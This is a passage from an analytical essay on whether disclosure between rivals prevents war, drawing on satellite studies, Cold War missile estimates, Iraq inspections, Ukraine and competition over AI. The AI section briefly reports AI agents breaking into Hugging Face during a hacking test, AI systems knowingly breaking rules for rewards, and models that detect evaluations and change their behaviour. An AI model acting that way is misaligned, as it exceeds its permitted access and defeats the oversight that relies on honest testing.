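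The most direct statistical evidence on the effect of openness itself comes from *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021). It examines pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, recording which states had reconnaissance satellites and which pairs had militarised disputes with heavy casualties. The period begins about a decade before the first such satellites, so it includes years when no state had them.

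Serious disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that states with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack. This held after they accounted for material power, distance, alliances and continuing rivalries. On Good Authority, a political science site, they report that, in a limited test, commercial satellite images, widely available since about 2000, also seemed to reduce the risk.

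If transparency prevents war, as Van Evera claims, we would expect this result. But the explanation Early and Gartzke stress most is the loss of surprise, which can prevent an attack without correcting anyone's estimate of relative power.

Suppose A and B agree that A would have a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacked by surprise and a 0.4 chance if B saw the attack coming. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a surprise attack is worth 0.6 to A, more than the 0.4 of the stake it already holds. Demanding a larger share would alert B, so A attacks without warning. Once B has satellites, an attack is worth only 0.3 and A stays at peace, even though neither government has changed its mind about the size or quality of any army.

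Similarly, in the earlier example from 1914, satellites would let each side watch the other's railways and barracks, which would reduce the benefit of attacking first and make a settlement possible.

The results offer a rough way to tell the explanations apart. If satellites prevented war only by removing surprise, only the target's satellites should matter, because an attacker's satellites do not warn its victim. The attacker's satellites should matter too if they also corrected its overconfidence by showing it the forces it had to beat. Early and Gartzke find fewer serious disputes when the potential attacker has satellites, which is the result in their study that most favours the mutual optimism thesis.

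Early and Gartzke, however, explain it differently. A spy who finds a gap in an enemy's defences must keep quiet about it, or the enemy will close it, so the discovery is useful mainly in an attack. Everyone knows which countries have satellites, and hiding from them is difficult. Early and Gartzke argue that when both sides can see an advantage and neither can undo it, the weaker side makes concessions. This is close to Blainey's view that agreement about strength keeps the peace, but the agreement could come from knowing who owns the satellites, whatever the photographs contain. American photographs did change estimates of Soviet missile forces in the Cold War, but counting disputes cannot show how often that happened or whether it prevented any fighting.

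States with reconnaissance satellites are also rich and technically advanced, and few countries would attack them in any case. Early and Gartzke controlled for material power, which captures some of this. The effect of nuclear weapons is harder to separate from that of satellites, because for most of the period nearly every state with its own reconnaissance satellites also had a nuclear arsenal. When both states in a pair had satellites, each could usually destroy the other's cities, which could account for much of the especially strong effect in those pairs.

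Another problem is that governments decide how much to find out. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa note in a 2026 working paper that theories of war usually treat gaps in information as given, although states can pay to learn more about their own strength and readiness. States can also pay to learn about a rival. A government that intends to avoid war may invest in early-warning satellites, while one planning an attack may invest in finding targets. In the first case, researchers would credit the satellites for a peace that the government already wanted.

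Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested this finding soon after the study was published. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on the border, Early and Gartzke wrote that an invasion large enough to succeed without surprise would be costly, and that this "could give Putin pause". Russia invaded the following month, even though its preparations had been widely observed. The invasion shows that an attacker who expects to win anyway can go ahead despite a visible build-up, though one war does not refute a finding about probabilities.

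After Russia invaded Ukraine, Gartzke and Early still argued that satellites make aggression less useful, because Ukrainian soldiers could see where Russia was preparing to strike. Their argument had shifted somewhat, from satellites preventing an attack to satellites making it less likely to succeed.

### Whether battles bring estimates together

Wittman's account of how wars end implies that fighting should bring the two sides' estimates together. Fey quotes a later version of this view, in which the estimates converge only after consistent results on the battlefield. Battles are more informative than prewar displays of strength because they are much harder to fake. Researchers can test the claim without knowing what either side believed, by checking whether wars become more likely to end as the fighting accumulates.

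In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) used a US Army dataset of 379 battles between 35 pairs of enemies, from the Russo-Japanese War to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. He treated each battle as a point at which the war might have ended, and measured the information available by the number of days on which the two armies had fought.

He compared two theories of what fighting reveals. If it corrects estimates of who will win, the chance of peace should keep rising with each day of battle. If it reveals resolve, the chance of peace should rise at first and then fall. Some governments enter a war because a bluff failed, and they quickly look for a way out. The wars that remain are between enemies who would have fought even if they had known everything about each other.

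Ramsay found that the chance of two enemies stopping the fighting rose over the first 30 or 40 battle days, then declined for a long time. After 250 to 300 battle days, they were less likely to stop than at their first battle. The chance rose again only in the longest wars, perhaps because one side was exhausted. Ramsay concludes that the results cast doubt on the idea that wars last until the two sides' estimates of success converge, and better fit the theory about resolve.

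Ramsay also found that wars were less likely to end when the side that had started them was winning more battles than it lost, and more likely to end when it was losing, as one would expect if early victories confirmed an attacker's hopes and defeats reduced them. But this relation disappeared when he removed battle days from the model, so it is not very secure. A battle that departed sharply from the earlier trend seemed to raise the chance of peace from about 8 percent to 25 percent at most, and it may have had no effect, perhaps because leaders reasonably treat one surprising battle as luck.

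The decline after 40 days is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks. The invented figures below describe 100 wars, half of them easy to settle and half hard. In every war, the chance of peace rises at each stage.

| Stage of fighting | Chance that an easy war ends | Chance that a stubborn war ends | Share of all remaining wars that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 23.0% |
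| 3 | 60% | 7% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 8% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 80% | 9% | 12.2% |

The last column rises slightly and then falls, although fighting makes peace more likely in both kinds of war. It falls because the wars that are easier to settle end first, so most of those left are harder to settle. Ramsay's theory about bluffing also relies on some wars ending sooner than others, but the governments in the table could be learning about strength throughout. When he allowed for differences between individual wars and decades, the curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant.

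The data also mostly cover Western powers and Israel, and they leave out naval battles. An earlier check of eight battles from the wider dataset, which goes back to 1600, found that the data on them matched the historical record poorly, but Ramsay used only the twentieth-century battles, which are better documented. He counted a war as over after its last battle, whether it ended in a settlement or in one side's collapse, although convergence is a theory about settlements. Recoding the doubtful endings did not change his results, and neither did leaving out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars.

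A study with broader coverage reached a more favourable conclusion about learning. In *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) estimated the timing of each country's battle deaths in every interstate war on a standard list. He argues that settlement becomes more likely as fighting accumulates, and that countries make concessions when their battlefield results get worse. Short bursts of intense fighting do not make settlement more likely, which agrees with Ramsay's finding about surprising battles.

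Deaths are an imperfect measure of the information that fighting reveals. Min points out in *Words of War* that leaders may accept enormous losses to win an objective they consider vital, so heavy casualties can reflect determination as well as failure. Casualty figures can also be very uncertain. Historians' estimates for the battle of Manila in 1945 range from 100,000 to 500,000. Long wars make either measure harder to interpret, because both sides grow poorer and more tired while they learn. They might settle after two years because of poverty and exhaustion, even if neither has changed its estimate of the odds.

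Min's dataset covers 92 wars between 1823 and 2003 and records the days on which the enemies negotiated. These days fell into 189 separate periods, which took up 17 percent of all days of war. Only about a quarter of these periods ended a war. Talks that the enemies sought themselves ended the war 34 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for talks that came mainly from outside pressure. Governments probably seek talks when they are already close to a deal, so the difference does not prove that talking brought peace. It does suggest that talks achieve little while the two sides still disagree about what further fighting would bring.

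Weisiger's *Logics of War* combines statistics on two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies. He concludes that when leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, they usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly limited losses. He attributes the longest and most destructive wars to other causes, particularly the belief that the enemy cannot be trusted to keep any peace. His findings match the early rise in Ramsay's curve and imply that disclosure before a war would more often prevent a short war than a catastrophic one.

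Estimates may also change when a new leader takes over. In the 2016 article, Weisiger finds that new leaders with no political ties to the one who began the war are more likely to take power when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. The pattern is strongest in autocracies. Defeats could cause both the change of leader and the peace, so the new leader's judgement may matter less than it appears. If it does matter, reports from the front were not enough to end the war, since the old leader had the same reports and did not act on them.

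## Case histories of disclosure between rivals

Early and Gartzke found that states with reconnaissance satellites had fewer serious disputes, but this does not show what governments learned from the pictures. We can partly work that out for the first years of satellite photography, because American intelligence agencies recorded their estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, both before and after they could see its launch sites.

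### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a dangerous and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history the CIA has since declassified, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact.

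The table shows how many Soviet launchers the agencies expected in the middle of 1961. The September figures describe the force at about the time of writing.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

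Later analysis put the true number in mid-1961 at four.

Corona, an American satellite programme, produced the first usable satellite photographs in August 1960, but the US estimate of Soviet missiles did not fall to between 10 and 25 until thirteen months later. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, wrongly writes that it fell within a month, after a single successful flight. The early pictures were less sharp than those from the U-2 spy plane, and the first Corona flight found no direct evidence of missile deployment. In May 1961 the CIA still believed that 50 to 100 missiles was the most likely figure, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

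Other evidence helped analysts understand the photographs. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Tests of a new missile suggested that Moscow had decided not to build many of the first type, which was cumbersome and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts also learned that deployed launch sites looked much like those at the test range, so they knew what to search for. By September they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), as published by the U.S. State Department.

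Wide coverage mattered because it let the Americans draw conclusions from what the photographs did not show. If the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes scattered at random, photographs of a twentieth of the country would have had a 60 percent chance of missing them all. With photographs of half the country, the chance would have been about one in a thousand.

Some of the error was avoidable even before the satellites flew. CIA analysts had calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no sign of such an effort. In the August 1960 estimate, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were treating this lack of evidence as uninformative. The Air Force concluded that the searchers had missed the missiles.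 Parkinson and Potter think the dissents in this estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services, and a higher estimate of Soviet missiles certainly strengthened the case for building more American ones.

After seeing the photographs, even the Air Force cut its estimate for mid-1961, from 200 launchers to about 50. It still expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. The true figure was 91, and the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963 put the number then in operation at 105 to 120. The majority's forecast was good partly because sites take a long time to build, so an agency that can photograph construction knows a fair amount about the missiles that will be in place two years later.

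### Fear of inferiority

The missile gap was the opposite of mutual optimism. The Americans overrated Soviet forces, and Khrushchev knew how weak those forces were. If each side had estimated its chance of winning a war, the two estimates would probably have added up to less than 1, which by the inequality makes a settlement easier to find.

A country that expects its rival to overtake it may want to fight first, even if that expectation is wrong. According to Muszyński-Sulima, President Truman seriously considered a first strike during the Korean War, when American agencies knew very little about Soviet forces, and the air force general Curtis LeMay argued for preventive war. In 1956 the Air Force thought the Soviet Union already had about 100 of its new long-range bombers. U-2 photographs of the main Soviet bomber bases then showed none of them. Such evidence prevents a war only if fear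 of being overtaken would otherwise have led to one, and nobody can say how close the United States came to starting one.

The effect on the arms race is clearer. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the supposed missile gap helped set patterns of competition that lasted through the Cold War and beyond. U-2 flights had given President Eisenhower evidence that the Soviet Union was not building bombers or missiles at full speed. But the flights violated Soviet airspace, so he kept them secret even from most of Congress. Congress distrusted figures whose source it could not examine, and it kept military budgets high. Two Senate committees were openly sceptical when the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, presented the lower estimates to them in January 1960.

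Muszyński-Sulima credits the satellites with cooling the arms race. Military spending did fall as a share of the American economy between about 1962 and 1965, but better information did not reverse the American build-up that fear had helped to start. By his own figures, the United States went from 860 ICBMs in 1964 to 935 in 1965, years after the missile gap had disappeared from the estimates. The number of bombers fell from 1,100 to 800 over the same year, so the combined total shrank. In 1964 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union had no more than 197 missiles capable of reaching the United States.

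The Americans' new knowledge also meant that Khrushchev could no longer benefit from his bluff. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding, and in October a senior Pentagon official publicly described American superiority. Some historians think this was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, the disclosure that calmed Washington also contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. During that crisis, though, satellite pictures of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations, and Muszyński-Sulima believes the pictures helped President Kennedy judge that Moscow was not preparing for a major war.

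The satellites were a much poorer guide to Soviet plans. In its 1964 estimate, the CIA judged that Moscow was not trying to match the American arsenal, reasoning in part that the United States would detect the attempt and respond. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

### Open Skies

Eisenhower had first tried to get this information by agreement. At a summit in Geneva in 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them, a plan known as Open Skies. Khrushchev refused. Muszyński-Sulima attributes this to the fact that Soviet spies were already successful in the United States, which left Moscow with less to gain. The Soviet government also had a good deal to lose, because its forces were weak but had a reputation for strength.

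Even without a treaty, satellites gave both countries much of what Eisenhower had wanted. The Soviet Union stopped protesting about American satellites in 1963, once it had its own. In SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning mainly satellites, and not to hide its weapons from them. Neither side wanted foreign inspectors inside its bases, and satellites made it easier to verify an agreement while protecting military secrets.

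The idea of observation flights returned at the end of the Cold War. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice, with officials from the observed country on board and agreed limits on the cameras. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures. By 2020 the 34 members had made more than 1,500 flights.

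The Open Skies Treaty was most useful to countries without reconnaissance satellites. The United States and Russia could already see more from space than with the cameras the treaty allowed, but they could share the jointly taken pictures with allies more easily than secret satellite pictures. The flights also gave members regular practice in cooperation, although it is hard to credit them with preventing any particular war.

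The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and near the Georgian border. Russia denied breaking the rules and withdrew in December 2021. The treaty stayed in force among the remaining members, nearly all of them European, but it no longer allowed flights over Russia or the United States, the two countries with the most to reveal.

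Russia was massing troops around Ukraine when it withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty. Leaving the treaty did not hide the troops, since commercial and government satellites were already photographing them. The treaty's collapse is therefore better evidence of how bad relations had become than of a new shortage of information.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. They soon found that the nuclear programme was much larger than outsiders had known. In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) mentions these inspections among the cases in which greater openness confirmed a rival's worst fears.

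Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present and without keeping proper records, so it then had trouble proving that they were gone. Each time inspectors learned of something else it had concealed, such as the biological programme it admitted to in 1995, they had more reason to suspect that other weapons remained.

Saddam Hussein also had reasons to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had disarmed. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction if he kept inspectors out. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and relied heavily on chemical weapons. He could not prove to Washington that he had disarmed without also proving it to Tehran. Saddam had an interest in giving this account because it made his defiance look prudent, but it fits his situation.

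Inspections also carried a military risk. Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq as an example of the conflict between verification and security. American intelligence agencies used the inspection teams to gather information about Saddam's security forces, which were among the targets when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998.

Saddam might have accepted these dangers if cooperation had made him safer overall. Suppose that full openness would have raised the risk of an Iranian attack by ten percentage points, and that he thought an American attack would be equally bad for him. Openness would then have been worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of an American attack by more than ten points. He had reason to doubt that it would, because in October 1998 the United States adopted a law supporting the removal of his government, and disclosing his weapons facilities could not remove its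 objection to his rule.

Debs describes this as a problem of assurance. A threat to attack Iraq for obstructing the inspectors works only if Iraq believes it will be safe if it cooperates. If Washington would gain from a war either way, Iraq should expect an attack whatever it does and has no reason to cooperate. Debs doubts that this problem is enough to explain wars in general, because a weak state that expects harsher demands later can insist on better terms now. Iraq could have asked for an end to sanctions before opening everything to the inspectors, but Washington could have restored the sanctions later, when Iraq could no longer undo its disclosures.

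Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. They found no stockpiles, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American government did not accept this and treated gaps in Iraq's records as signs of concealment, much as the Air Force had once assumed that Soviet missiles were in places not yet photographed. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search teams later confirmed that the stockpiles did not exist.

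Even if Washington had believed the inspectors, it is uncertain how this would have affected its willingness to fight. An Iraq without chemical weapons was a smaller threat, which weakened the stated reason for war, but Washington could also expect to defeat it with fewer losses. The inspectors' findings would have reassured a government that feared Iraq's weapons, but might have encouraged one that mainly wanted Saddam gone.

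Saddam also misjudged the United States. Interviews with captured Iraqi officials suggest he believed that French and Russian opposition would restrain it, or that fear of casualties would stop its army short of Baghdad. This was the kind of optimism Blainey described, and inspections of Iraq could not have corrected it because it was about what the Americans would do.

Later rulers drew lessons from Iraq and Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, gave up a small nuclear weapons programme after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. Debs notes that Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical when John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018.

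### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

The United States tried a different kind of disclosure before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It published what it had learned about Russia's plans. In early December 2021 American officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In February they described a Russian plan to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv.

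The evidence for the build-up itself was hard to dispute. In January, Gartzke and Early pointed out on Good Authority that Russia denied that it meant to use the troops but did not deny having gathered them. They argued that satellites can reveal what a government is doing but not why. To explain why Russia had gathered the troops, Washington had to rely on secret sources that it could describe but not show.

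Many listeners were therefore unconvinced. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly warned against panic, and several European governments thought Putin was bluffing. Some remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons. Shortly after the invasion, France's most senior military officer, Thierry Burkhard, said in *Le Monde* that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to be enormously costly, and so had thought Russia would choose another course. The French understood the war better than most analysts did but failed to foresee it. They seem to have assumed that Moscow shared their estimate.

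The disclosures helped allies prepare sanctions and made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war. They may also have raised the losses Moscow expected from fighting. But they gave it no information about Ukrainian resistance, and raising expected losses alone may not be enough to make a settlement possible. If Russia put its chance of victory at 0.9, Ukraine put its own at 0.5, and each expected to lose 0.1 by fighting, their expected payoffs from war would total 1.2, more than the 1 that a settlement could divide between them. Doubling Russia's expected losses would reduce the total only to 1.1. Lowering Russia's estimate of its chance of victory to 0.6 instead would reduce the total to 0.9, which would leave room for a settlement.

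Washington could hardly have supplied that correction, because American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

### What worked in Lindley's cases

In a 2007 book, the political scientist Dan Lindley studied how international arrangements make rivals more transparent to each other. He examined five crises that the European great powers handled together between 1814 and the 1830s, through the system of meetings known as the Concert of Europe, and four United Nations peacekeeping missions. In each case, he traced whether the arrangement had provided new information and what followed.

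| Arrangement | Main audience | What Lindley found |
|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Great powers | Faster threats and bargains, which helped to end two crises peacefully |
| Cyprus | Greek and Turkish Cypriot sides | Suspicion often outlasted the UN's reports |
| Golan Heights | Israel and Syria | Inspections added little to what each side's spies knew |
| Namibia | Voters | Information campaigns calmed rumours, and 96 percent voted |
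| Cambodia | Voters | Radio and other campaigns calmed rumours, and 90 percent voted |

In Cambodia, some voters feared that the pencils in polling booths contained transmitters that would reveal their choices, and UN broadcasts successfully reassured them. But these voters had little other information and did not command armies. Rival governments have their own intelligence services and more reason to suspect deception.

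In Cyprus the two sides argued over whether building work along the buffer zone was a permitted repair or a forbidden improvement. The peacekeepers could inspect the work, but sometimes nothing they reported would calm the other side. Their reports were more useful for pressuring whichever side had broken the rules. Lindley concludes that openness calms fears only within a "Goldilocks zone", where people are misinformed, lack good sources of their own, and are not too suspicious to accept new information.

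The Concert of Europe provides the closest match to the mutual optimism thesis. In late 1814 Russia occupied Poland and supported Prussia's claim to Saxony. Tsar Alexander boasted of having 200,000 men in the duchy of Warsaw, and a Prussian minister said resistance to his plans amounted to a declaration of war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, told Alexander about it the next day. Russia made Prussia back down, and the crisis soon ended.

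As in the earlier example of a secret ally, disclosure probably brought the two sides' estimates of victory closer together. Castlereagh's rivals believed him, perhaps because they could ask Austrian and French ministers in the same city. But the treaty was only a day old, and it changed the balance of power as well as revealing it, so Russia and Prussia may have judged their opponents correctly until the new alliance formed.

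Withholding information sometimes helped too. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria after their 1973 war, he filtered and slowed what each side heard from the other, and Lindley thinks this almost certainly prevented deadlock or worse. Lindley still considers openness more often useful than harmful, though its benefits were usually moderate. None of the Concert crises he examined ended in a war between the great powers, so we cannot tell from them how often similar disclosures fail to prevent war.

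### Which errors disclosure corrected

In these episodes, disclosure was best at correcting mistakes about things that already existed and that an outsider could check, such as missile launchers, bombers or a signed treaty. It was less effective at correcting mistakes about what a rival wanted. The Air Force accepted the lower count of Soviet launchers but kept predicting a faster build-up than its colleagues did, and American leaders still distrusted Saddam after the inspectors found nothing.

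Disclosure did not correct beliefs about how hard an opponent would fight, which are central to the argument about optimism. Saddam misjudged the Americans and Putin misjudged the Ukrainians, and the published information addressed neither mistake. The Polish-Saxon crisis of 1814–15 may be an exception, but there Britain, Austria and France revealed a promise to fight, and Russia and Prussia never tested it.

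The missile gap remains the clearest success because the Americans wrongly believed they were falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, obtained the evidence themselves and changed their minds. However, they did so without Soviet consent, and the belief they corrected was pessimistic.

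## What rival states can know about each other's AI progress

American analysts could eventually count Soviet missile sites from space. Satellites can also photograph the data centres that train and run AI systems, but the images do not show how capable those systems are. If AI came to affect the outcome of a war, two governments could agree on everything the images show and still disagree about who would win.

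Delaney's online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations of war, hidden information and untrustworthy promises, to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work). He thinks outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public sources, but will find it much harder to learn which algorithms it runs and what the resulting models can do. He expects this to become harder still as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. He considers untrustworthy promises a greater danger than hidden information.

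*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of separately written papers, contains differing views on how much this secrecy matters. Sarah Kreps argues that AI progress has no visible indicator comparable to a missile count, because the important advances are in data, private code and companies' own computers. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

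Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting", so rivals will probably reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. They might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Undetected cyberattacks could have the same effect. A government that has secretly broken into its enemy's military networks expects to do better in a war, while the enemy does not yet expect to do worse. This resembles the secret alliances that Bas and Schub studied.

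Nobody has yet traced a conflict to this mechanism. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States and Israel. The argument is a prediction that depends on what governments can find out about each other's AI and how much AI would change the result of a war.

### What outsiders can see

| What a rival wants to know | How it can find out | What stays uncertain |
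|---|---|---|
| How much computing power a country has | Satellite images, energy use, chip supplies | How much of it goes into training new models |
| How good its algorithms are | Spies and theft | Whether the stolen version is the latest one |
| What its best models can do | Testing the models it has released | What the unreleased models can do |
| How much AI speeds up its research | Statements by its companies | Whether the statements are accurate |
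| How well its armed forces use AI | Exercises and recent wars | How they would do against a strong enemy |

Rival states that accurately count each other's computer chips can still misjudge each other's AI capability, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. Suppose countries A and B each have 10 units of computing power, both know this, and each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined AI capability. If A has secretly found an algorithm that doubles what its chips can do, A puts its chance at two thirds while B still puts its own at a half, so the two estimates add up to 1.17. If both have secretly made such a discovery, each puts its chance at two thirds and the sum is 1.33, although the true odds are even.

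Real wars do not depend on AI alone, so this example exaggerates the danger. The danger depends largely on how much the technology would change the odds, as with Slantchev's untested weapon. If having the better AI would raise a country's chance of winning by only 0.1, even complete disagreement about who has it would raise the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances to no more than 1.1.

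Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. They also think such a project would be easy to distinguish from commercial AI. But in the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI in general are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Both views could be right, since an unusually large data centre could reveal a project without showing how close it was to success.

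Spies could narrow the gap in knowledge. Delaney thinks a government with agents inside its rival's leading AI project would have a decent idea of the rival's capabilities and plans. Katzke and Futerman think perfect secrecy is impossible and point out that the Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work.

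A country that steals a rival's model learns what the model can do and also acquires its abilities. The theft therefore narrows the real gap between the two countries as well as their disagreement about it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma, because rivals will keep pace if their espionage works and will have more reason to attack if it fails.

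But a government rarely tells its rival what its spies have found. If Chinese agents discovered that an American model was stronger than Beijing had thought, Washington might still believe that Beijing underrated the model, which is the kind of misunderstanding Chadefaux described. One state may also spy more successfully than the other, and Fey and Ramsay showed that informing only one side can cause a war when the peace terms are fixed.

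Developers may not know everything about their own systems either. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. It also means that a government could open its records to a rival in good faith and still omit something important that nobody on its own side had noticed.

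### How far estimates differ

Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capability imprecise, unscientific and often inaccurate. They add that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may therefore still have it.

An AI model's abilities can be hard to measure even with direct access to the model. METR, an American research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied several-fold depending on the scoring rules, and METR did not consider them robust. METR could test the model directly, but a foreign intelligence agency could not do the same with an unreleased model. Two governments that chose different scoring rules could reach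 very different conclusions from the same results.

How much AI speeds up research is even harder to check. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the American company Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. A rival government cannot repeat the measurement, and it may suspect the company of exaggerating to attract investors.

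The figure would also be hard to interpret even if everyone accepted it. If AI instantly did 26 percent of the work that people used to do, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If AI mostly did extra work that nobody had thought worth doing, research would hardly speed up at all. Over two years, the two readings differ by about eight months of progress.

Companies also hold back finished models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. A company with a weak model could not easily have produced them, so they are more convincing than a bare claim. Like a military parade, they demonstrate a capability without handing it over. But they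 are little evidence of how the model would perform in a cyberattack or on a battlefield.

Experts disagree even more about the future. Three contributors to the RAND collection, all writing in 2025, gave these forecasts:

- Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.
- Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that countries would then need more than a few years to integrate it into their economies and armed forces.
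- Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years.

Different definitions explain part of this spread, but secrets probably explain little of it, since all three rely mainly on public evidence. If the advisers of two governments disagreed in the same way, showing each other their models might not bring their views closer. Fey and Ramsay's theorem would not rule out war between the governments, because it assumes a common prior, which they would lack.

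### What the two governments seem to believe

In September 2026, President Trump declared, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Rendall and colleagues quote this alongside his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president has reason to make such public boasts whatever his intelligence agencies tell him. Two years earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The recommendation could equally reflect fear of losing the lead or confidence in it.

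The available scores support the American claim, at least for models that outsiders can test. In September 2026, the leading American model scored 58 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its best open model, which anyone can download, scored 46.3. These scores don't cover unreleased models, and nobody knows how large a gap on such an index would change the result of a battle.

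Chinese beliefs are harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists arguments for and against the premise that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Mueller, who does not claim to know Chinese policy, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at using it. He says they might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

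If Mueller's guess is right, the two governments could agree that American models are better and still be mutually optimistic. Washington would count on inventing the technology first and Beijing on deploying it faster, and comparing models would not settle that disagreement. Debs described a similar pattern in wars between unequal opponents, where each side sees a different path to victory. Fearon, in the RAND collection, thinks the most important military effects of AGI may depend on who uses it to make their arms industry more efficient, which he believes has more to do with government and society than with AI.

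### Three ways to misjudge a rival's AI

Governments could misjudge each other's AI in at least three ways, which carry different dangers. The numbers below are invented.

| What the governments believe | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think they are ahead | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No settlement, if fighting is cheap enough |
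| Both think they are behind | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A faster race |
| They agree about today but not about the future | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | A preventive attack |

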